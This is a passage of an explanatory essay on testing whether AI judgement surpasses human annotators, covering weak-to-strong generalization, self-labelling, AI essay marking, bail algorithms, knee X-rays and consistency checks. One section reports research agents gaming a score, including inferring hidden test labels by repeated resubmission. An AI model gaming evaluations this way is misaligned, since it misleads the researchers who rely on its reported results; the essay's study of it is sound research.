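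Later work relaxes the assumptions further. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers. It replaces the convex set with mixtures of *k* classifiers, which adds an error that vanishes as *k* grows. Its training method also measures the difference between student and supervisor in the opposite direction from usual. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and the requirement that the student be able to represent the truth. Its bound on the student's average error adds a residual term and guarantees a gain only if the misfit is larger than the residual. The residual depends on the student's distance from the true answers, so nobody can calculate it from the weak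 labels alone.

Disagreement therefore doesn't prove a gain by itself. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example. Each case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*, and the misfit is 1.

| True answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
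|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student does worse than its supervisor if the first formula is true and better if the second is. The inputs, labels and student's answers are the same either way, so no amount of unlabelled data could show which formula is true. The misfit theorem doesn't apply because the truth depends on *v*, which the student can't use. A limited number of correct labels can show which formula is true. For the linear students that Li and Cai analyse, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many relevant differences remain unresolved, not on the student's size.

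### Choosing which weak labels to trust

The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to train on. Li and Cai describe two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error, 5. Students trained on them have an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the students can reproduce the supervisors' largest mistakes.

A developer with only one supervisor can still choose which of its labels to train on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, a *trust function*, to use the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether its label is right. They trained it on a dataset with known answers, used it to score the supervisor's labels on another dataset, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. On multiple-choice questions, students trained on these labels performed significantly better than students trained on correct labels in one of eight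 comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant in five others.

The chess results were more mixed. A supervisor from the Qwen3 family of models solved only 6.9% of puzzles, but a large student trained on its trusted answers solved 44.1%. Training on the same number of puzzles with the correct moves gave 39.9%. With models from the OLMo2 family, the largest student solved 41.5%, well short of the 54.5% from training on correct moves.

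A student trained on the supervisor's labels can beat one trained on correct labels because the trust function also selects useful examples. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the recorded ones, the large Qwen3 student still solved 43.6%. The replacement changed under 5% of the moves, yet students of all four sizes did slightly worse. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, often rated the supervisor's "wrong" moves above the recorded ones, so some of the model's apparent errors were actually errors in the reference moves.

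The method needs correct labels for some task, though not the task of interest. It also worked poorly when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Gains under different preferences

Le and colleagues tested whether reward models keep their advantage on preferences that somebody else collected. They trained each supervisor and student on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, and tested them on other datasets about the same quality. The datasets differed in their questions, answer styles and instructions to annotators.

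The gain varied widely between datasets, and a good result on the training dataset did not reliably predict performance on others. One student trained in the ordinary way beat its supervisor by 1.74 percentage points on its training dataset, 5.79 points on a second dataset and 0.60 points on a third. Another student, trained with the confidence reward, had a PGR above 15 on its training dataset but was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor on a different one.

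Ordinary students fell an average of 6.37 points short of the ceiling on new datasets, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to weak supervision. Most of the loss also occurred with correct labels, because a model trained on one group's preferences had to predict another's. Penalising the student for moving its internal activations far from their pretrained values helped overall, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points lower than its supervisor on a new dataset.

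### Training without the supervisor's labels

If weak labels mainly bring out knowledge a strong model already has, the model might manage without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models generated themselves.

Their algorithm looks for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. Suppose that the task is to mark solutions to maths problems as true or false. If the labels track correctness, the model can recognise the pattern and predict the next label confidently. If they are random, it can't. The algorithm scores a set of labels as

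score = *α* × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given the others) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, for instance, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. It picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often, which helps it escape poor early choices. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final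 accuracy fell only moderately.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models on test questions.

| Task | Using correct labels | Using crowdsourced labels | Using the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

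The comparison with crowdsourced labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because each training label came from one person while each test answer was the majority vote of four people. Training on the model's own labels matched those majority votes better than training on single annotators' labels did, but this doesn't show that the model judged helpfulness better than people.

The blog task is stronger evidence because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 pairs of posts, and the model was right about 80% of the time without seeing any correct labels. Wen and colleagues chose the task because models are far better at it than people, not because they wanted a model that guesses bloggers' gender.

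Resistance to random errors doesn't explain these results. When the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own, the model learned less from them. The method fails when the model can't guess which preference it is meant to learn, and a supervisor's labels are then indispensable. For example, when the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better, it did no better than chance.

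Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the chatbot did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models gave the scores, so the result depends on that model's judgement.

### AI agents search for better methods

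In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate this research. They set up nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that could propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The agents' task was to get the highest PGR on a set of chatbot preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one.

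Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they were free to invent new methods.

Many of the agents' methods combined the weak labels with the student's own opinion. One, which scored 0.78, estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each kind of case. Suppose that the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B, and the supervisor is right about such cases 60% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of

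(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

so the student trains on a label that still leans towards A. The method repeats the calculation as the student improves.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also did well on new tasks after some tuning, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

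The researchers then tried an agent's method, the one that scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance. They didn't test the best-scoring method, so the trial doesn't show whether it would have worked. They attribute the result to the pretrained model's own preferences being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

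The agents also gamed the score. On maths, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without consulting the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained many copies with different random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Agents also worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR had risen. The researchers had predicted none of this. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the PGR of 0.97 may be too high. The results on maths and coding are better evidence that the best method works.

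### Can a small model stand in for people?

All these experiments depend on correct labels that the student doesn't see. Researchers use them to calculate the ceiling and the PGR, and often to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against these labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks for later. The automated agents needed a score from hidden labels after every attempt. A company whose model judged better than any available person would have no such labels. It could still use the training methods, but would find it much harder to tell whether they had worked.

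The students may also have had an unfair advantage. They were trained on huge amounts of human writing, which probably included better answers to many of the test questions than their supervisors gave. Supervision then only had to bring out what the students had already learned. A model that surpasses all people can't have been trained on human judgements better than its own, and its knowledge may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that students can surpass their supervisors without this advantage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had learned from pictures without any labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet.

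Human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. Little in a large language model's training teaches it how a small model goes wrong, but much of its training text reflects what people believe, including their misconceptions. If annotators share a bias, the model may already be able to predict it, and fine-tuning on their labels could teach it to answer as they would. The published gains would then be too optimistic a guide to human supervision. But before labeling a case, people can discuss it, look things up or ask the strong model for help, which the small supervisors in these experiments could not do. Burns and colleagues suggested testing the comparison between small models and human supervisors by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models.

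## When is a model's judgement fairer than the annotator's?

A model's judgement is fairer than an annotator's if it treats similar cases more consistently, reacts less to features that shouldn't count, and spreads its mistakes more evenly between groups of people. A model can do better than people on one of these and worse on another, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee any of them. In the earlier spelling example, the model was more accurate than any annotator but still marked down every American-spelled essay.

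### How to test for fairness

The simplest test is to submit the same case twice. People often give different answers, as the doctors grading eye photographs did. The economist Mullainathan describes this problem in criminal courts, where different judges treat similar defendants very differently and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. A model that repeats its answers is fairer in this respect, because the result doesn't depend on who judged the case or when.

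A developer can test whether an irrelevant feature affects a model's marks by changing only that feature. For example, they could give the model two copies of each essay, one in American spelling and one in British, and compare the average marks. But somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant. This is easy for spelling conventions if the marking rules exclude them, but harder for length, because a longer essay may contain more argument. Changing an irrelevant feature can also alter a relevant one. For example, someone typing out a handwritten essay may correct some of the writer's mistakes.

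Reviewers can find out whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group by measuring each group's error rate against an independent target, meaning an answer that doesn't come from the annotators. In a hypothetical example, 100 essays are by native speakers and 100 are by non-native speakers, and 60 in each group deserve to pass. The annotators judge the native speakers' essays correctly but fail 20 of the non-native speakers' essays that deserve to pass. One model copies the annotators exactly, and another is always right.

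| | Agreement with annotators: native speakers | Agreement with annotators: non-native speakers | Deserving non-native speakers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the annotators | 100% | 100% | 20 of 60 |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 80% | 0 of 60 |

A developer who took the annotators' labels as the standard would conclude that the second model works worse for non-native speakers, although it is the only one that treats them fairly.

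The direction of the mistakes also matters. If a model wrongly passes ten people in one group and wrongly fails ten in another group of the same size, the two groups have equal error rates, but the mistakes disadvantage only the second group.

### Consistent but unfair

A perfectly consistent marker can still be seriously unfair. Suppose a program gives an essay one mark for every ten words. A concise essay of 450 words that deserves 70 gets 45, and a padded essay of 900 words that deserves 50 gets 90. The program gives the same marks each time the essays are resubmitted, and handwriting and the writer's name don't affect them, but it always penalises concise writers. A human marker whose marks vary randomly around the deserved mark, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would give different marks on resubmission but would still put these two essays in the right order about 92% of the time.

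Early essay-marking software worked much like this. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, an interview with the assessment specialist Daisy Christodoulou, the first automated marker dates from 1968. It was consistent and agreed well with human marks, but it judged largely by length, which tends to correlate with quality. Researchers later showed that a writer could get the top mark by repeating one paragraph 37 times. Christodoulou would rather have a model that ignores length and agrees with people 80% of the time than one that uses length and agrees 95% of the time, because the second would get much worse once pupils worked out that it rewarded length.

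### School essays judged in pairs

Christodoulou is director of education at No More Marking, a British company that sells assessments of school writing. Teachers using its system choose the better of two pieces of writing instead of giving marks, and a statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a score for each piece. Since 2025 the company has also offered AI judges, and it recommends that they make 90% of the choices. The AI is a language model that works from written criteria. The company did not train it on these teachers' decisions, so the results can show only how a model compares with people doing the same job, not whether a model surpassed the people it learned from.

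No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils at 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Two people usually agree about 85% of the time, according to Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment*.

No More Marking measures a disagreement by the gap between the two pieces' scores, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. Half of the 22,913 disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart. In 324 cases the gap was more than 80 points, about twice the scale's standard deviation. The company says all the really big disagreements so far have been human errors, though it has found a few smaller ones in which it thinks the AI was wrong. The biggest disagreement involved a piece in handwriting so bad that the teacher apparently missed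 how good it was. In other cases, teachers had clicked the wrong button.

This account is plausible because a low rate of slips could produce all 324 cases. If the company paired pieces at random and the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of the pairs, or 21,000, would be more than 80 points apart. Teachers would have chosen the lower-scoring piece in only about 1.5% of those.

But the comparison favours the AI. In a typical assessment, AI judges see each piece about 18 times, and its score combines their choices. An occasional AI mistake therefore has little effect on the score, whereas each mistake by a teacher counts as a disagreement. A consistent AI bias, such as a preference for long essays, could produce many moderate disagreements instead of a few very large ones.

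The review was also limited. No More Marking's *So, can AI assess writing?* describes the first trial, in which the company examined the ten biggest disagreements and spoke to some of the teachers involved. For later assessments, according to No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?*, the company reviewed the big disagreements and asked the participating schools to do the same. The company sells the product it was reviewing, and neither account mentions hiding from reviewers which choice was the AI's. Reviewing only large disagreements also misses any mistakes that the AI and the teachers share.

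The evidence on handwriting is better than the rest because some of it comes from the people who made the mistakes. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* describes a teacher who looked at a pair again and admitted that poor handwriting had influenced her too much. It also quotes examiners studied in 2018 by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, including one who remarked, "Scruffy writing, can't be bothered writing too much".

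The AI avoids this bias because it judges a typed transcript, but the transcription can introduce errors. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, after nearly half a million pieces of writing, the company had still found no major disagreement in which the AI's judging was at fault. However, the AI sometimes improved a pupil's work while transcribing it, adding sense that wasn't in the original, and this could lead to a wrong result. The company attributes these errors to transcription rather than judging, though they are just as unfair to a pupil who loses to an improved version of someone else's work. It says it has a way to catch and correct them.

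No More Marking's *Human judging with AI transcriptions* (2025) explains that teachers can now switch between the handwritten page and the transcript. The company could use this feature to test for handwriting bias by randomly showing some teachers the handwriting and others a carefully checked transcript of the same pair. The difference in their choices would measure the effect of handwriting. This would be stronger evidence than a teacher's change of mind after learning that the AI disagreed.

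### University essays marked out of 100

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study led by the University of Cambridge and published in May 2026, reached much less favourable conclusions. Psychologists and AI researchers collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for their degrees at three universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every essay out of 100. The researchers combined the models' marks and compared them with the official ones.

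| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | .65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | .50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | .36 |

Over all 761 essays, that comes to a match of about 44%. The researchers' likely explanation for the differences, given in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, is that marks varied least at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in supervised exams, and most at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. When most essays belong in one or two bands, a marker who always gives middling marks will often be right. The 63% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models understood the Cambridge essays better, although their ranking of those essays was also closer to the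 examiners'.

The models were consistent. When the researchers resubmitted 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. The models also agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners. But all three bunched their marks towards the middle. On average, every model gave several points less to essays that examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays marked at 50. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model, some of which described the expected spread of marks and warned against bunching, but even the best versions didn't eliminate it.

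An example shows how such consistency can hide unfairness. In British universities, 70 is usually the lowest mark for a first, the top class of degree. Suppose that in a class of 100, ten essays deserve 76, eighty deserve 62 and ten deserve 48. One marker halves the gap between each essay's deserved mark and 62. Another marks without bias but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points.

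| | Marker who bunches | Marker who varies |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| Same mark on resubmission | Always | Rarely |
| Essays worth 76 that get a first | None (all get 69) | About 9 in 10 |

The first marker has a lower average error and is more consistent, but denies a first to every student who earned one. A second reading often corrects the other marker's mistakes, but the first marker will give those students' essays 69 every time. Averaging several models doesn't help if they all bunch their scores, and OpRaise found that combining the three models did not correct the bias.

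If bunching were the only problem, a university could fix it by stretching the marks out again. In the example, doubling each mark's distance from 62 would make every mark correct. But stretching doesn't change the order of the essays, and the real models' rankings differed considerably from the examiners'.

Some of the apparent bunching may come from errors in the examiners' marks, which OpRaise treated as the truth while acknowledging that they are imperfect. Some essays that examiners mark at 75 deserve less and received the higher mark by chance. If the true quality of essays averaged 62 with a standard deviation of 6 points, and examiners added random errors with a standard deviation of 4, essays marked at 75 would deserve 71 on average. A perfect marker would therefore also give them "several points" less than the examiners did.

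The spread of the marks shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In the same example, a perfect marker's marks would have 83% of the spread of the examiners' marks. The models' figures ranged from 82% for Claude at Nottingham to 47% for Gemini at Cambridge. If these are ratios of standard deviations, random error could account for Claude's figure. To account for Gemini's, it would have to make up 78% of the variance in official marks that had already gone through the university's usual checks. To measure how much of the gap comes from the models, several new examiners could mark the highest- and lowest-rated essays without seeing any earlier marks.

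The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary or more complex sentences. The effects were small, and examiners' marks had almost no relationship with these features. This makes it unlikely that the models were detecting something the examiners also valued, but the researchers didn't test the effect directly by altering essays. If vocabulary raises the mark for equally good arguments, students writing in a second language could be at a disadvantage. Neither OpRaise nor No More Marking reports error rates by students' first language, sex or ethnicity, so we can't tell from their results whether the AI was fairer to any of these groups.

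The two sets of results may differ partly because the tasks differed. A judge who must choose between two essays can't give both a middling mark. No More Marking had also tried asking AI for marks, but gave up because the AI made baffling errors. Even with choices between essays, the company's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* shows a hint of bunching in primary schools that had chosen AI judges, compared with schools that had not. Both groups averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 with teachers.

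That difference could mean that the teachers' scores contained extra random error, with a standard deviation of about 24 points (√(46² − 39²)). If so, their correlation with pupils' results on another assessment should have been about 15% lower. Christodoulou and Wheadon describe the correlations for AI-judged and teacher-judged schools as "remarkably similar", which suggests that random error isn't the full explanation. But the schools chose whether AI or teachers did the judging, so their pupils may have differed to begin with.

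### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

No later outcome shows what mark an essay deserved. Bail decisions seem easier to check, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make this prediction and compared its decisions with those of American judges. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers found these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

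The difficulty is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 20 of them make threats in court, which the records don't mention. The judge jails those 20 and releases the rest, of whom 8 commit crimes. An algorithm trained on the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for all 100. If 12 of the jailed defendants would have committed crimes, the true figure is 20%, and the algorithm would release people whom the judge was right to jail, while still looking accurate on the available data.

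Kleinberg and colleagues partly dealt with this by relying on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know the outcomes of all 90, so they can have the algorithm pick ten of them to jail and compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released. Both groups are the same size and come from similar pools of defendants, so less crime in the first would mean that the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

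This comparison can test which other people to jail beyond those the lenient judge jailed, but not whether to release people whom even lenient judges jail. Any estimate for those people depends on assumptions about how they would have behaved if released. Economists have since used comparisons at equal release rates to study judges who override an algorithm's advice. If release rates aren't equal, a judge who prefers to release more people could look like a poor judge of risk.

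Missing outcomes also make it harder to test for racial fairness. A fair system should treat Black and white defendants the same when they pose the same risk, but researchers can observe that risk only for defendants whom judges released. If judges jail 40% of one group and 20% of the other, the share of missing outcomes is twice as high for the first group. The recorded outcomes may also depend on police decisions. If a study counts arrests as crimes, and police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, an algorithm that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate that group's risk.

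Even with complete data, less crime would not by itself make the algorithm's decisions better. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as racial inequity, or about violent crime in particular. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, which answers part of this objection.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

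Researchers can sometimes avoid annotators' bias by training a model on something other than the annotators' labels. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* highlights a study by Pierson and colleagues (2021) because they built their model specifically to remedy a health disparity. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades miss something inside it. The standard grading system's developers worked with white British patients decades ago.

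Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades, but only as a secondary task to help it find medically relevant features. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not in the training data.

On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologists' grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same predicted pain, so the grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Differences by income and education showed a similar pattern. Networks trained on diverse samples accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large sample without any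 Black patients.

The grades could affect treatment, since patients with more severe grades are more likely to get surgery. Pierson and colleagues calculated that replacing the grades with the network's predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for a knee replacement from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether those patients would benefit from the operation. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used.

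Later work showed why that last limitation matters. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on the same collection of X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee can't reveal. The models scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Such models can rely on clues like differences in X-ray equipment between clinics, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When the researchers tried to block one clue, the models relied on another.

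The same thing could produce a misleading result about pain. If one clinic had more Black patients and also more patients in severe pain, a network that recognised the clinic's equipment could account for part of the racial gap without detecting anything in the knee. Pierson and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that the network depended on image artefacts or on a single clinic. They also found that it predicted pain better than the grades did, even among patients of the same race. The beer and bean results don't show that those checks failed, but they show how easily a model can find clues that nobody thought to check for. Testing the network on patients from other hospitals, as Pierson and colleagues recommended, would be a much stronger check, because clues from the original clinics' equipment would be less likely to work there.

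## How can better judgement be detected without assuming the annotators are right?

Evidence that a model judges better than its annotators can come from later events, planted cases with known answers, contradictions between related answers, or the pattern of agreement among several judges. None of these methods treats the annotators' labels as the truth, but each relies on some other assumption. The alternative annotator test compares a model with individual annotators, but it uses the remaining annotators as the standard.

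### Waiting for the outcome

If a model and an expert both predict an event, the outcome shows which was right. Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Luo and colleagues, in which language models and human experts predicted the results of neuroscience experiments. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%.

Cases where a model and an expert make the same prediction don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose they predict 1,000 yes/no outcomes and differ on 100. If they were equally good, the model would be right in 60 or more of those 100 cases only about 3% of the time. Being right in 75 would be strong evidence that the model predicts these outcomes better, even though its overall accuracy would be only 5 percentage points higher.

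A model can also beat the human average without beating most of the humans. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam in which three people score 80, 80 and 20, and a model scores 70. The model is well above the human average of 60, but it beats only one of the three people.

Outcomes aren't always available. As with bail, the decision may prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened. A model tested on past events may also have been trained on text that describes them. And the outcome may differ slightly from what the judge was supposed to assess.

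Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, ran into several of these problems when testing AI systems that propose research questions in astronomy. The systems could use only papers published before a cutoff date, and Mao used later papers to check whether astronomers had answered the questions. But a good question can go unanswered because nobody has built the necessary telescope, and a weak one can attract papers because it is fashionable. To rule out memorised answers, Mao also fixed a list of 200 questions in August 2026 and will compare them only with papers published from 2027 to 2030.

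Someone or something must still decide whether a later paper answers a question. Mao mainly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for this, so the "outcomes" were themselves judgements that needed checking.

### Planting cases with known answers

When there will be no outcome to check the judgements against, a developer can mix in cases whose answers they already know. For example, they might insert a false claim into an essay and see whether the model and the annotators notice it.

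Mao tested GPT-4.1 in a similar way. For each question, the model normally received summaries of eight later papers found by a search and judged whether any of them had dealt with the question. Its answer was yes for 67 of 90 questions. Mao then replaced each question's papers with those found for a different question, so the right answer should almost always have been no. The model's answer was still yes for 18 of the 90.

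Mao treats those 18 as mistakes, but some may not be. All the questions were about astronomy, so a paper found for one might be relevant to another, especially if the other was vague. The number of yes answers fell from 12 to 1 out of 16 for one set of specific questions, but only from 11 to 5 out of 16 for a set of generic ones. So a planted case has a known answer only if the person who made it was careful.

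Planted cases may also be easier than real ones. A paper about the right planet that measures the wrong gas is much harder to reject than one about an unrelated star, but swapping papers at random rarely produces such a close match. Mao's test therefore shows that the model can usually recognise irrelevant papers, but it may make more mistakes when those papers look relevant.

The same difficulty affects most planted cases, because developers can plant only mistakes they know how to make. Suppose a developer plants 100 comments containing well-known slurs, and the annotators catch 90 while the model catches 99. The platform's real abuse may consist mostly of coded insults that only some communities recognise. If the annotators catch 60% of those and the model 40%, the model scores higher on the test but is worse at judging most of the real abuse. An inserted sentence may also differ in style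 from the surrounding text, so a model could find it without understanding why it is false.

Developers can reduce these problems by planting real cases that were once difficult but that later evidence has settled. Such cases are harder to collect, and the model must not have seen the answers.

### Finding contradictions

Checking a judge's answers for contradictions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the correct answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, Argentina's chance of surviving the World Cup group stage must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament. A model that gives a lower figure for the group stage has made at least one wrong forecast, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

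Chess is a good test because the best programs play far better than any person, so people can't reliably correct the programs' evaluations. But even a beginner knows that some positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
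|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. Once Black had played it, the program put Black's chance at 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they searched for them deliberately instead of choosing boards at random.

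They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, to forecast future events. The table gives the share of tests with a strong contradiction, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
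| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) over time do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The scores for different rules measure different things, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, but Fluri and colleagues found that this explained less than 20% of the strong contradictions between answers to reworded questions.

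In a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo received the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions in which the charge was more or less serious or the suspect had committed more or fewer earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version. The test doesn't require knowing how any suspect would have behaved on bail. It does rely on the legal principle that a worse record should never help a suspect, which few people would dispute.

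### Why consistency doesn't prove correctness

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, and these add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong by at least 10 percentage points. If the model had answered 70% and 30%, the numbers would add up correctly, but the true chance of the event could still be 5%.

The same logic limits what we can learn from contradictions about a model and its annotators. Suppose both judge 100 comments in two wordings with the same meaning, making 200 yes/no judgements each. The annotators contradict themselves on 30 comments and the model on 5. Each contradiction contains exactly one mistake, while each consistent pair contains either none or two. The annotators therefore made between 30 and 170 mistakes and the model between 5 and 195, so the model may be much less accurate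 despite being more consistent.

Fluri and colleagues suspect that the model was fairly consistent about bail because the records contained only a few facts, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. Such a rule can give consistent but wrong answers, as the program that marked essays by length did.

Later work found that consistency can still be a useful clue. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how contradictory a model's forecasts were by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins. The researchers compared this measure, and a second one based on statistical tests, with the models' forecasting errors.

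Paleka and colleagues found that models that contradicted themselves less usually forecast better. When all ten consistency rules were combined, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. Correlations for individual rules varied more. A rule about conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set, while the rule that an event's chances of happening and not happening must add up to 100% had a correlation of −0.36 on another. The study tested few models, and the correlation probably arises partly because more capable models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

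They then tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more accurate by asking it several related questions and adjusting the answers until they were consistent. This reduced the kind of contradiction the method targeted, but it didn't reliably reduce other kinds or improve the forecasts. A model can also pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50% to every question.

Consistency can also be a clue in translation. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) scores models by how well they preserve a text's meaning through a series of changes. For two language pairs, its scores, which use no reference translations, correlated above 0.8 with established translation measures. This shows that the methods rank models similarly, but not that either would detect a mistake the other missed.

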